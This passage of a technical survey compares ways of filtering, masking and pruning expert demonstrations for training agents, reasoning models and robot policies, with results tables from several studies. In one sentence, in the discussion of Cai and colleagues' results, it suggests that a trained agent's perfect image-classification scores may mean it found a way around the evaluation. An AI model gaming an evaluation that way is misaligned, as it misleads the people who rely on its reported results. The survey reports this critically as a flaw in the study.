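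More practice from the beginning does not seem to be enough, though. In a single-round test on the small WebShop set, the student stayed below 40% with eleven attempts per task, about the same as after training on GPT-4's successes. EEF reached 40% with two attempts, one from the beginning and one from partway through an expert trajectory. If the student never goes to the next page, starting over mostly produces the same failure.

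Exploring GPT-3.5's trajectories helped the student more than exploring GPT-4's, even though GPT-3.5 succeeded in only 23.2% of tasks and GPT-4 in 35.6%. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's trajectories offered something new, since the student had already trained on GPT-4's successes. Filtering by outcome would have kept less than a quarter of GPT-3.5's trajectories.

The test for useful actions is noisy because the student gets only one try from each point. Suppose the student would succeed 30% of the time from any point, so the expert's actions make no difference. There is a 58% chance that it fails from the beginning and succeeds from at least one of the five later points, which would make the expert's actions look useful when they weren't. This does limited damage, because the resulting demonstration still ends in success. A more serious limitation is that the developer must be able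 to restart the task from any point, which is easy in a simulated store but often impossible on a real website.

### Filtering can raise the average and still remove a skill

On the large WebShop set, training on only the successful demonstrations beat training on all of them by 9.2 points. But the students trained only on successes still lacked the navigation skills that EEF later supplied. A developer who looked only at the average score would have concluded that the filter had done no harm.

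The two WebShop sets also show how the effect of filtering changes as data grows. The small set is a random quarter of the large one. Moving from the small set to the large one raised the score from training on successes alone by 6.8 points and lowered the score from training on unfiltered data by 2.4. The small set contained only 1,045 successes, and at that size the benefit of removing errors seems to have offset the harm of losing examples. With 4,106 successes, the student had enough good examples to learn from, and including the 7,232 failures mostly hurt its performance.

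### Why the 2026 experiments disagree

In 2026 several groups repeated the comparison with stronger experts and got conflicting results.

In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts at command-line tasks. Keeping only the attempts that passed their tests cut the student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 12.4% to 5.06%. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.7-Max as the expert and a 27-billion-parameter student. Filtering made almost no difference for tasks involving one software project, but seemed to help with harder tasks that required the agent to study a second project before changing the first. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro carry out tasks on copies of real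 websites, and filtering raised their 9-billion-parameter student's score by 4.5 points.

| Study and data | Share kept | Unfiltered (trajectories) | Successes only (trajectories) | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, large WebShop set | 36% | 37.2% (11,338) | 46.4% (4,106) | +9.2 |
| Same, small WebShop set | 37% | 39.6% (2,835) | 39.6% (1,045) | 0 |
| Same, ScienceWorld | 70% | 53.0% (2,120) | 61.0% (1,489) | +8.0 |
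| Pi and colleagues, generated command-line tasks | 32% | 12.4% (264,207) | 5.06% (83,448) | −7.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, one project | 72% | 56.0% (35,100) | 56.4% (25,400) | +0.4 |
| Same, two projects | 49% | 53.2% (7,100) | 55.4% (3,500) | +2.2 |
| Lù and Reddy, websites | 77% | 37.0% (2,999) | 41.5% (2,322) | +4.5 |

Cai and colleagues also report that selecting successes worked best, but not on every task. The student trained on successes beat the one trained on unfiltered data on nine of 13 tasks and did worse on the other four. They did not repeat the runs, so it is unclear how much of this was chance. The student trained on successes also scored 100% on both image-classification tasks. Perfect accuracy on those datasets is implausible for an ordinary classifier, so the student may have found a way around the evaluation.

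The amount of data can't explain the cases where filtering helped, because the smaller set did at least as well as the larger one. Lù and Reddy found that a student trained on 715 successes did as well as one trained on 2,999 unfiltered attempts. Slinko and colleagues' software agents did slightly better with the successful half of the data than with all of it.

The smaller dataset could explain why filtering hurt Pi and colleagues' student. The filtered student saw less than a third as many trajectories as the unfiltered one. Both went through their data twice in batches of 128, so the filtered student also received only about 1,300 training updates, compared with about 4,100. Training another student on a random sample of 83,448 unfiltered trajectories would have separated the effect of size from the effect of selection, but the researchers did not do this. A large cut doesn't always hurt,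 since Lan and colleagues' filter removed almost as large a share of the WebShop data and still helped.

The kinds of task that survive filtering may matter more than the number of trajectories. Pi and colleagues created some tasks by adapting existing problems and others by combining several command-line skills. Training on 124,366 unfiltered trajectories from the adapted tasks gave a score of 6.18%, while training on 139,841 from the skill-based tasks gave 12.4%, as much as training on both kinds together. If the filter removed more of the skill-based tasks, that alone could explain much of the drop.

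Wu and colleagues compared three ways of doubling a dataset, which is the closest any of these studies came to testing the loss of whole tasks. The original dataset had 17,558 projects, each with one task and one solution. Adding a second solution to every task raised the score from 53.2% to 53.9%, adding a second task to every project raised it to 53.8%, and adding another 17,558 projects raised it to 56.0%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, but they suggest that losing an entire project does more harm than losing one of several attempts at it.

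Pi and colleagues also tested a milder filter that removed only the trajectories the expert had not completed. This removed 60% of the data, and the score fell from 12.4% to 6.74%. Most of the damage therefore came from removing unfinished attempts. Also removing the attempts that failed the tests lowered the score by another 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

An attempt that runs out of time may consist mostly of sensible commands, even though it doesn't show the student how to finish. Harder tasks probably take longer, so keeping only completed attempts would favour easy tasks in much the same way as keeping only successful ones. Filtering by length can do this too. Cai and colleagues dropped trajectories that were too long for the student to process in full, which made up about 35% of the raw data.

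**Strength of the expert and the student.** The expert's success rate alone does not predict whether filtering helps. Filters kept similar shares of the WebShop and command-line data, 36% and 32%, but had opposite effects. The student's starting level may be more important. Pi and colleagues' student solved only 2.5% of the benchmark before training and had to learn basics such as how to format a command for the agent program, which it could learn equally well from failed and successful demonstrations. Wu and colleagues' student already solved 46.2%, and Lù and Reddy's 31.0%, so they had less to learn from the ordinary steps in failed demonstrations. Slinko and colleagues' student is a counterexample, since it started at 7.0% and filtering still helped it slightly.

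Wu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more for harder tasks, because it gained 2.2 points where the expert succeeded 49% of the time and 0.4 where it succeeded 72% of the time. Repeated runs of the same student varied by 2 to 3 points, so this is weak evidence. On harder tasks, the unfiltered data should contain more mistakes to copy, but the filter should also remove more examples of skills that the student cannot learn elsewhere. Which effect is larger will depend on the test tasks, and a benchmark full of easy tasks would hide the loss of those skills.

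A filter can discard correct demonstrations if its checker is unreliable. Suppose half of 1,000 attempts are correct, and a faulty set of tests rejects 40% of the correct ones and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. The filter throws away 200 correct demonstrations, and one in seven of those it keeps is wrong. Pi and colleagues had a language model write the tests for their tasks without producing a worked solution, so some of the discarded attempts may have been correct.

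None of the studies measured how much such errors affected the student, but Lù and Reddy provide some indirect evidence. A language model judged their demonstrations using hints about the expected result, such as the name of a file that a project should contain. With 600 trajectories in each case, removing the hints lowered the student's score from 37.8% to 35.4%, a difference of only about nine of the 381 test tasks. Lù and Reddy did not compare the judge with human checkers, so it is unclear how many failures it let through even with the hints.

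A model can learn more from a demonstration that fails at the last step than from one in which the expert misunderstood the request. None of the studies separated these two kinds of failure before comparing filters. The best evidence comes from EEF, where including whole failures lowered the score on the large WebShop set but including only selected parts of them raised it.

Wu and colleagues made a related choice with conversations in which a simulated user keeps asking for changes. They cut failed rounds from the end of each conversation but kept earlier failures that the expert later fixed. Of the 3,079 conversations they kept, 69.6% contained such a repair. Adding this data to the single-project demonstrations raised the score from 18.4 to 21.0 on a test with repeated requests. The same amount of data produced without checks after each round gave only 18.8. The simulated user also based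 its complaints on the checks, so the checks improved the conversations themselves as well as the selection.

The command-line result is the only large loss in the table, and several of these causes were present at once. The student was a beginner, most of the discarded attempts were unfinished, and the tests may have rejected correct work. The result is good evidence that a success filter can cause a large loss, but it doesn't show that failed demonstrations are generally better than nothing.

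### Choosing successes by how the expert reached them

Some successful runs are poor demonstrations. An agent may search aimlessly for eight turns, find the answer by chance and pass the final check. A process filter scores the steps as well as the result.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, make the only comparison here between filtered and unfiltered demonstration sets of the same size. They collected about 20,000 trajectories from several strong models. One group of students trained on 5,000 successes chosen at random, and another on the 5,000 successes with the best process scores. The comparison therefore tests the value of choosing among successes, but does not test whether to include failures.

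A language model scored each turn on four qualities, using written criteria for the task. The score for a turn is

$$s = g\,(0.4\,e + 0.4\,i + 0.2\,v)$$

where g measures whether the step serves the goal, e its efficiency, i how well it uses the available information, and v whether the agent checks its results. Each lies between 0 and 1. A step that pursues the wrong goal scores zero, however efficient it is. The trajectory's score is the average over its turns, and the filter requires at least 0.65.

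| Student | Average task score before training | After 5,000 random successes | After 5,000 successes with the best process scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.285 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.439 | 0.479 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.505 | 0.551 | 0.637 |

Selecting by process roughly tripled the gain at every size. The task score measures results separately from the process score, so the students didn't just learn to raise their process scores. However, the strongest expert may have produced a disproportionate share of the best-scoring trajectories, which would account for part of the benefit. Some of the demonstrations and test tasks also came from the same earlier benchmark, which may have favoured one set of demonstrations over the other.

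Gao and colleagues combined process and outcome filters. Their process filter removed attempts with known bad habits, such as changing the training recipe again and again without examining any errors. On a scale where 0 means no improvement and 100 matches the official fine-tuned model, the results were:

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Process only | 30.66 |
| Outcome only | 26.13 |
| Both | 53.29 |

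The agent trained with the outcome filter alone completed no training runs in two of the 12 test settings, although all its demonstrations had ended in an improvement. The experts' successes evidently included habits that worked less well for the student. But more than half of the combined filter's lead over the process filter came from one of the four benchmarks. The researchers also don't give the sizes of the single-filter sets or include an agent trained on unfiltered data, so the experiment can't show how much either filter helped by itself.

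A process filter can tolerate some mistakes. In the page-count bug fix, suppose the wrong edit scores 0.2 and the other six steps score 0.8. The average is 0.71, so the trajectory passes *ClawTrack*'s threshold and the student still trains on the recovery. If the expert takes longer to recover and three of the seven steps score 0.2, the average falls to 0.54 and the filter removes the whole attempt. A shopper who looks through five pages of results before finding the right lamp could also lose points for efficiency. Keeping the skill of turning the page then depends on whether the grader recognises that the search was necessary.

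## Can single steps be removed without breaking the plan?

A process filter that averages over a whole trajectory can throw away a good recovery because of the mistakes around it. Deleting or masking only the bad steps avoids this, but the student learns different things from deletion than from masking.

### The same six steps, deleted and masked

Suppose a company's sales report has stopped working, and an agent repairs it.

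| Step | The agent's action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the sales report | It fails: no column named "price" |
| 2 | List the columns in the data file | "date", "item", "unit_price" |
| 3 | Rename "unit_price" to "price" in the data file | File saved |
| 4 | Run all the reports | The sales report works, but the tax report fails: no column named "unit_price" |
| 5 | Change the column's name back | File saved |
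| 6 | Edit the sales report to read "unit_price", then run everything | Both reports work |

Step 3 is the mistake because it repairs one report by breaking another. As in the page-count bug fix, if only that step is deleted, the agent still reverses a change that nobody made.

Deleting steps 3 to 5 leaves a sensible three-step repair. It trains the student to edit the sales report right after listing the columns, which is the best action at that point. But if the student renames the column anyway, it has no example of how to undo the change.

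Masking step 3 keeps that example, but the student doesn't learn what to do after step 2, because the only action recorded there is masked. If the student already tended to rename columns, training on this demonstration won't stop it. The student may learn the right action from other demonstrations that show it in a similar situation. A developer could also train on both the masked version and the three-step version.

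In the weighted loss, masking sets a bad step's weight to 0 and leaves every history unchanged. Deletion also removes the bad step's penalty, but it takes the step out of every later history, which can cause the student to give good actions a low probability. If the student gives step 5 a probability of 0.6 with the full history, the penalty is about 0.5. If the probability falls to 0.01 because the renaming is missing, the penalty is 4.6, and training pushes the student hard toward an action that the shortened history doesn't explain.

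Masking works best when a good response follows the mistake, so some researchers add one. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a larger model monitor a 7-billion-parameter student and correct its mistakes. In one shopping task, the student had to buy a beige bath brush but selected green. The larger model wrote a short reflection on the error and selected beige. The researchers masked the wrong click and trained the student on the reflection and correction. A student trained on 708 such trajectories and half of the expert data did better on three benchmarks than one trained on all the expert data. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea within a single written answer, masking a wrong first attempt and training on the critique and revision that follow.

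### Step Rejection Fine-Tuning

Slinko and colleagues used masking to recover useful steps from failed attempts at fixing software. They counted mistakes in 20 trajectories and found that they made up at most 24% of the steps in a failed attempt, so discarding the whole attempt wastes a lot of good work. They had Claude 4 Sonnet label every step as good, unnecessary or harmful, without telling it which attempts had succeeded. Labelling 5,000 trajectories cost $660. They masked the harmful steps and trained on the rest.

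| Training data | Bugs fixed | Bugs fixed at least once in seven attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 successes (ordinary RFT) | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Both sets, nothing masked | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Both sets, harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both sets, harmful steps masked in all trajectories | 29.4% | 41.2% |

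Adding the masked failures to the successes raised the score from 30.9% to 32.2%. The share of bugs fixed at least once in seven attempts stayed at 45.8%, so the extra data seems to have made the student more reliable on bugs it could already fix.

The 1.3-point gain is small. The researchers report a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points, but two students trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by almost as much, 1.1 points on average. Training on the failures alone is a better test, because the researchers did it with five students. The two trained with masking scored 29.8% and 29.5%, higher than all three trained without it (28.8%, 27.7% and 29.1%). That would happen by chance one time in ten.

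The critic's labels were also poor. It missed most of the harmful steps, so they stayed among the training targets, and 40% of the hand-labelled steps it marked as harmful were not harmful. A better critic might produce a larger gain, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where also masking the harmful steps in the successful trajectories lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, although the critic had flagged only 4.1% of the steps in those trajectories. That student also fixed the narrowest range of bugs of any in the table. If seeds vary as much as the researchers measured, chance alone would produce a gap of 2.8 points about one time in 20, so it is an unlikely but possible explanation.

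Faulty labels are another possible cause. Successful attempts probably contain fewer harmful steps, so a larger share of the steps flagged in them would be false alarms. The critic's instructions also made some false alarms likely. The critic was instructed to imagine the shortest correct path and compare each step with it, and opening an irrelevant file was listed as an example of harm. An agent that doesn't yet know where the bug is will open some irrelevant files, and in a successful attempt that search ended in a fix.

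The result doesn't show that masking mistakes in successful trajectories is generally harmful. The researchers did not train a student on the masked successes alone, so they could not separate the effect of those masks from any interaction with the failures. Ouyang and colleagues, with their satellite-data agents, masked errors in successful trajectories and got better students, as did another group that used a much simpler rule to find the errors.

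### Masking only the errors that a program can detect

Tao and colleagues searched the terminal's output for error messages and masked the responses that had caused them. A typical case is a request to see lines 345 to 381 of a file with only 380 lines. Such a request is wrong whatever the agent is planning, so it can be masked without knowing the plan.

They tested masking with and without a curriculum that starts with short trajectories and adds longer ones later.

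| Student and training order | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| 8B, short trajectories first | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| 32B, ordinary | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| 32B, short trajectories first | 50.4% | 52.6% |

The gain was between 2.0 and 3.0 points in all four comparisons. It varied less than the gain from Slinko and colleagues' critic, even though the rule misses any mistake that produces no error message.

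The exemption for errors from reproducing a bug or running tests protects useful steps. When a user reports a crash, a careful agent first writes a short script to trigger it, so an error message means that the step worked. Without the exemption, training would skip the most useful scripts and keep those that failed to reproduce the bug.

The students needed this training. In 39% of the smaller student's early failures, it had not reproduced the bug, and this kind of failure disappeared with more training. Tao and colleagues did not train a student without the exemption, so the exemption's effect on the score is unknown.

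*Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent called ROME, uses a broader rule that masks any turn that triggers an error during tool execution, as well as turns that are redundant or highly similar to others. Taken literally, this rule could mask both the crashing script and the repeated test runs after each edit. Those test runs produce many similar turns, but they are a large part of the agent's strategy.

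Masking only part of a step can cause a different problem, malformed tool calls. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) compares masking only the markers at the start and end of each tool call with masking the whole call. On a tool-use benchmark, 4,424 of the student's 15,441 complete calls (29%) were malformed with only the markers masked, compared with 33 of 11,905 (0.3%) with the whole call masked.

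The same paper tested a mask that removed every training signal that makes a token less likely. The student still learned the task it trained on, but in 726 of 800 attempts on the other benchmark, it called tools that did not exist. On-policy distillation normally supplies these negative signals in the student's own attempts. Behaviour cloning has no direct equivalent. It discourages an action only by making the expert's action more likely, so masking the expert's mistake doesn't teach the student to avoid it.

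### Deleting and shuffling written reasoning

The steps in a written solution to a mathematics problem also depend on one another, and researchers can alter them without running any software. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered such steps to test whether a student model learns more from their content or from how they fit together.

The researchers started with 4,618 correct solutions in which the expert, QwQ-32B-Preview, had tried approaches, checked them and changed course. A 32-billion-parameter student model averaged 56.7% on four mathematics benchmarks before training on these solutions and 66.3% afterward. The researchers then trained other students on altered versions of the solutions.

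Changes to the content did limited damage. Training on the same number of solutions with wrong final answers gave a score of 63.1%, which preserved two-thirds of the improvement. Removing every sentence with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think again" gave 63.0%. Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones gave 62.0%, but replacing all of them reduced the score to 2.7%.

To change the structure, the researchers split each solution into steps, then deleted some, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other solutions. They did not change the final write-up of the answer.

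| Share of steps altered | Deleted | Shuffled | Replaced with steps from other solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 63.7% |
| 67% | 53.5% | 57.2% | 52.0% |
| 100% | 49.5% | 56.1% | 44.5% |

Heavy changes to the structure removed all the benefit of training, and some left the student worse than it was before training. The students' responses still sounded like reasoning. After training on fully shuffled steps, over 92% of responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on replaced steps sometimes wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Deleting step 3 from the sales-report example could cause a similar error, in which the agent reverses a change it never made.

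The deletion results alone can't show that broken connections caused the damage, because students trained on demonstrations with deleted steps also wrote much shorter responses. Shuffling is better evidence because it keeps every step, and students trained on shuffled demonstrations still wrote long responses.

Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. Deleting or shuffling a third of the steps lowered the score by 4.0 points, slightly less than randomising 70% of the digits did. A solution with a wrong final answer may also be mostly correct, with one slip. And the researchers deleted steps at random, whereas a developer would try to delete steps the solution doesn't need.

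### When shorter reasoning helps

Some carefully chosen deletions improve the student. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, used a language model to sort each solution's steps into those that derive the answer and those that check it. They deleted different parts and trained two small students on what remained. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| What the researchers deleted | 7B student | 8B student |
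|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.0% | 57.7% |
| All the checking steps | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| All the steps that derive the answer | 41.5% | 38.1% |
| Both kinds of step | 18.1% | 10.4% |
| Only the connecting phrases in the checks | 30.4% | 31.8% |

Deleting all the checks raised both students' scores by more than 5 points. Both students probably still checked their work, because they had already trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and their answers were only 6 to 10% shorter after the experiment. The result therefore doesn't show that students can do without learning to check. More than half of the 8B student's gain also came from a competition with only 40 problems. Deleting only some of the checks had no consistent effect, with scores ranging from 4.1 points lower to 2.0 higher.

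The collapse after deleting the connecting phrases probably has little to do with reasoning. Both students scored 28.3% on AIME but 2.5% on AMC, an easier competition. A fault in how they presented their answers would explain that pattern better.

Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, separated repetition from error. All their demonstrations reached the right answer, but many tried the same approach several times or tried others that failed. The researchers first removed the repeated approaches, keeping at least one of each kind, and then removed the failed ones too. After each cut they lightly rewrote the text to keep it coherent. These are the AIME 2024 scores of two 14-billion-parameter students, each trained on a different expert's solutions:

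| Expert | Full solutions | Repeated approaches removed | Failed approaches removed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 33.3% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 40.0% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so each gain amounts to two more correct answers. The evidence for the losses is stronger, because removing the failed approaches also lowered both students' scores on two other mathematics benchmarks, and a 70-billion-parameter student did worse on all three. An 8-billion-parameter student had mixed results. Luo and colleagues found that removing the failed approaches also removed many mistakes that the expert later corrected, including examples of the expert rethinking its approach. It also left fewer different approaches for the student to learn from.

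A common repair is to rewrite the solution after cutting steps from it. In *DRP* (2025), a teacher model keeps, deletes, shortens or merges each step, then rewrites the whole solution to read smoothly. This is harder for an agent's trajectory, because the record includes what the computer returned. Rewriting the agent's words doesn't change those results, such as the tax report failing at step 4. To get an accurate shortened record, a developer would have to run the shortened sequence of actions and save the new results.

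How much a developer can delete depends on the task and the length of the original reasoning. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy stayed at or above 90% of its original level over a wide range of cuts, then fell sharply with larger ones. Cuts hurt accuracy more in mathematics than on general questions, which a student can often answer in several ways. Long solutions could be cut more than short ones because they repeated their main argument in different words.

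Lyu and colleagues also compared three automatic ways of choosing which steps to delete and found similar accuracy with each. They suggest that all three keep the same essential steps, but their figures give little support for this. When two of the methods each removed half of the steps, only 36% of the steps kept by either method were kept by both. Two random choices would give about 33%. A simpler explanation is that the steps repeat each other, so deleting one statement of an argument does little harm if another remains.

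This may not carry over to agents. A solution can state the same equation five times, but an agent usually lists the columns of a file only once, so deleting that step removes the information.

Students can also learn to leave steps out. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), students trained on school mathematics solutions cut to 70% of their length wrote answers about 30% shorter. Lyu and colleagues saw the same with short solutions, but students trained on shortened versions of long solutions stayed wordy. Shorter answers save computing time, but if the removed text was a check or a search for information rather than repetition, the student has learned to skip part of the expert's method.

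### Why a wasteful step is hard to recognise

Step 2 of the sales-report repair changes nothing, but without it the agent would not know which column name to use at step 6. A critic that looked only for progress might label the step unnecessary. The value of a step that gathers information depends on how the agent uses that information later.

A step can be worth taking even if it finds nothing. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of three files. An agent that opens them one by one will open one wrong file on average before it finds the bug. The finished record shows which files were irrelevant, but the agent had no way to know that beforehand. A critic that compares each step with the shortest path therefore penalizes the agent for opening wrong files, even though the search was sensible.

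Masking those steps changes the student's policy. With unlimited data, a student that minimises the weighted loss learns

$$\pi_w(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)\,w(h,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid h)\,w(h,b)}$$

where w(h,a) is the average weight that the filter gives to action a after history h. This is the formula for an outcome filter with the average weight in place of the chance of success. A step filter therefore improves the policy if it gives more weight to actions that are more likely to lead to success. If it gives them less, it can make the student worse than the expert.

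Suppose the expert begins 75% of its attempts by opening a file to look for the bug, and 90% of those attempts succeed. In the other 25%, it immediately edits a line that is likely to contain the bug, and 60% succeed. A developer keeps only the successful attempts. A critic then masks the first step wherever the opened file turned out to be irrelevant, as it did in two-thirds of the searches.

| First action | Attempts | Successes | Successes in which the first step is still a target |
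|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 750 | 675 | 225 |
| Edit immediately | 250 | 150 | 150 |

The expert succeeds 82.5% of the time. If the student can finish the job as well as the expert, a student trained on the successes without masks succeeds 84.5% of the time, because it searches first in 82% of its attempts. With the masks, it searches first in only 60% and succeeds 78% of the time. The critic was right that each masked file was irrelevant, but the student still learned to search less. Something similar may have happened when Slinko and colleagues masked steps in their student's successful demonstrations.

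A critic can do better if it considers the whole plan. In *ATLaS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read each expert trajectory, summarise its plan and sub-goals, and choose the most important steps, up to 30% of the total. They told it to look for steps that form a plan, make a key observation, take a decisive action or correct an earlier mistake. They then computed the training loss only on the chosen steps, but kept the others in the history.

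| Steps used as targets | Average on ten kinds of task seen in training | Average on four new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| All steps | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| The 30% that GPT-4o chose | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| The 30% that the student found hardest to predict | 53.2 | 22.1 |

Masking at least 70% of the steps improved the student when GPT-4o chose which ones to keep, probably because the student could already handle many of the routine steps. Keeping the steps that were hardest for the student to predict made it worse at new kinds of task than before training. A step can be hard to predict because it contains an important decision or because the expert made an odd choice.

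Another approach is to trace which later steps use a result. Developers used this kind of tracing to delete only the rounds whose results the expert never used again, and the student improved. Zhao and colleagues considered deleting a step only if it built on a single earlier step and a single later step built on it, which protects a result that several later steps rely on. They then measured how much harder the later text became to predict without the step.

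Tracing works less well for a search that finds nothing. Suppose the expert opens two irrelevant files, then opens a third and fixes the bug. It may never mention the first two files in its later reasoning, even though opening them ruled out two places to look. To measure the value of those two steps, a developer could restart the student before and after each step and compare how often it succeeds, much as the WebShop study did with GPT-4's failed attempts.

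## What happens when the demonstrations contain several strategies?

Experts often do the same task in different ways, and each way may work well on its own. A student that imitates all of them can learn a mixture that works badly. It may start with one expert's plan and finish with another's, or average two good actions into a bad one. Filtering can prevent this if it leaves one complete strategy in the data, but it can also cause the problem if it leaves parts of several.

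### Two routes around a pillar

Suppose a robot has to drive past a pillar. The expert goes left in 50 demonstrations and right in 50. The robot has time for three steering commands before it reaches the pillar. Each command moves it 30 cm sideways, and it must be at least 80 cm off centre to get past. In each demonstration, the expert steers in the same direction all three times and ends up 90 cm off centre.

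The student's only input is a forward camera image, which looks almost the same at all three steps. If it predicts a single number and training minimises the squared error, it learns the average of left and right, which is straight ahead. If it learns the probability of each command, it picks a side independently at each step, so its three commands match only a quarter of the time. If its input also includes its earlier commands, it can pick a side once and stay with it.

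| Demonstrations | Student that averages | Student that chooses afresh at each step | Student that sees its earlier commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 left, 50 right | Always crashes | Passes 25% of the time | Always passes |
| 45 left, 5 right | Always crashes | Passes 73% of the time | Always passes |
| 50 left | Always passes | Always passes | Always passes |

An outcome filter changes nothing here, because all 100 demonstrations succeeded. Keeping only the left-hand demonstrations fixes the problem. Removing most of the right-hand ones isn't enough for the student that averages, because each command then moves it 24 cm and it ends up 72 cm off centre.

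Suppose the robot must return to the centre after the pillar, so the expert steers right after passing on the left and left after passing on the right. A filter scores each half of a demonstration separately for smoothness and happens to keep the first half of the left-hand route and the second half of the right-hand one. The student learns to steer left before the pillar and left again after it, so it passes safely and then drives away from its goal. Every command it learned was correct in the original trajectory. Even a student that could tell which side it was on would have no example of returning from the left.

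### Averaging in practice

*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) describes a robot that had to push a block around an obstacle. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left and half went right. A policy trained by behaviour cloning with squared error pushed the block straight into the obstacle. In *ABC* (2022), behaviour cloning worked when trained on 1,000 trajectories to one corner of a simulated area or on 1,000 to another corner, but failed when trained on all 2,000 together.

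Roboticists have since built students that can represent several actions at once, such as the one in *Behavior Transformers* (2022). These can still produce actions that no expert would take. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues studied policies that turn a random number into an action. If a small change in the number can only slightly change the action, some numbers must produce actions between left and right. To avoid this, the policy must switch very sharply between left and right.

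Remembering the chosen route also helps. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the possible routes around nearby obstacles and trained a policy to select one using the goal and its previous choice. The policy succeeded in over 95% of simulated tests. The best of four methods that had to discover the routes from the data reached 43% in familiar settings and 20% in new ones. A hand-written rule that chose among the same calculated routes reached 79% and 67%, so supplying the routes accounted for much of the gain.

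Language-model agents are less likely to average the strategies, because they choose from a list of tokens and usually read the whole history. They can still mix them when the history doesn't show which one the expert was following.

### Demo-SCORE: letting the student's own attempts choose

A person may find it easy to pick up a spoon by its edge, while a robot that copies the grip keeps dropping it. Both the good and the bad grip appear in successful demonstrations, so an outcome filter cannot separate them. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, introduced Demo-SCORE, which uses the student's own results instead:

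1. Train a student on all the demonstrations.
2. Let versions of it saved at several points in training attempt the task.
3. Train small classifiers to predict from a single moment whether the attempt will succeed, and keep the one that predicts best on attempts by the last saved version.
4. Average its predictions over each demonstration, and drop the demonstrations that score below a threshold.
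5. Train the student again on the rest.

An outcome filter scores a strategy by the expert's success rate with it, while Demo-SCORE uses the student's. The difference matters when a strategy works well only for a strong expert.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to place a square nut on a peg. The researchers mixed demonstrations from a skilled person with successful ones from scripts that gripped the nut in other ways. These are averages over six mixtures:

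| Training data | Success with 100 attempts per saved version | Success with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| All demonstrations and the student's successes | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| All demonstrations and attempts, labelled by outcome | 87.1% | 81.2% |
| Demonstrations chosen by Demo-SCORE | 94.4% | 92.0% |

Demo-SCORE removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. The average fell to 88.5% when the classifier was not chosen using attempts by a different version of the student. In a second simulated task, which required two arms to insert a peg into a socket, the method averaged over 90%, compared with 79.9% for adding the student's successes.

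Filtering also worked on real robots, raising success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks: putting a spoon in a holder, moving a chocolate bar between plates, picking up a pen, and picking up a strawberry. For the strawberry, the filter mostly removed demonstrations in which the robot approached from above instead of from the side. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans and delivering it, filtering raised the student's success rate from 0% to 20%.

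This is the best evidence here that filtering can protect a strategy. The filter usually keeps or drops whole demonstrations, so each remaining plan is complete. In the nut task, dropping shorter pieces gave a similar average of 93.4%, but the strategies differed mainly in the grip, so one piece may have contained most of the difference.

The method can also discard a good strategy. A student may fail with a reliable but rare grip because it saw too few examples. The method could also discard recoveries. The moments after a slip will appear mostly in the student's failed attempts, so the classifier may give a low score to a demonstration in which the expert slips and recovers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can reduce the range of situations the student knows, and recommend it for the final stage of training, not for earlier training on broad data.

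### When there is no bad strategy to remove

The gains are much less certain when the demonstrations differ only in ordinary human skill. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 300 successful demonstrations of the nut task, from six people at three skill levels, to compare several filters with random subsets of the same size. One filter kept the shortest demonstrations, and another kept those that contributed most to a measure of variety. A third, CUPID (described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, 2026), estimates how much each demonstration helps or harms the student's performance on the task.

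| Share kept | Random | Shortest | CUPID | Most varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 41.7% |
| 50% | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| 75% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

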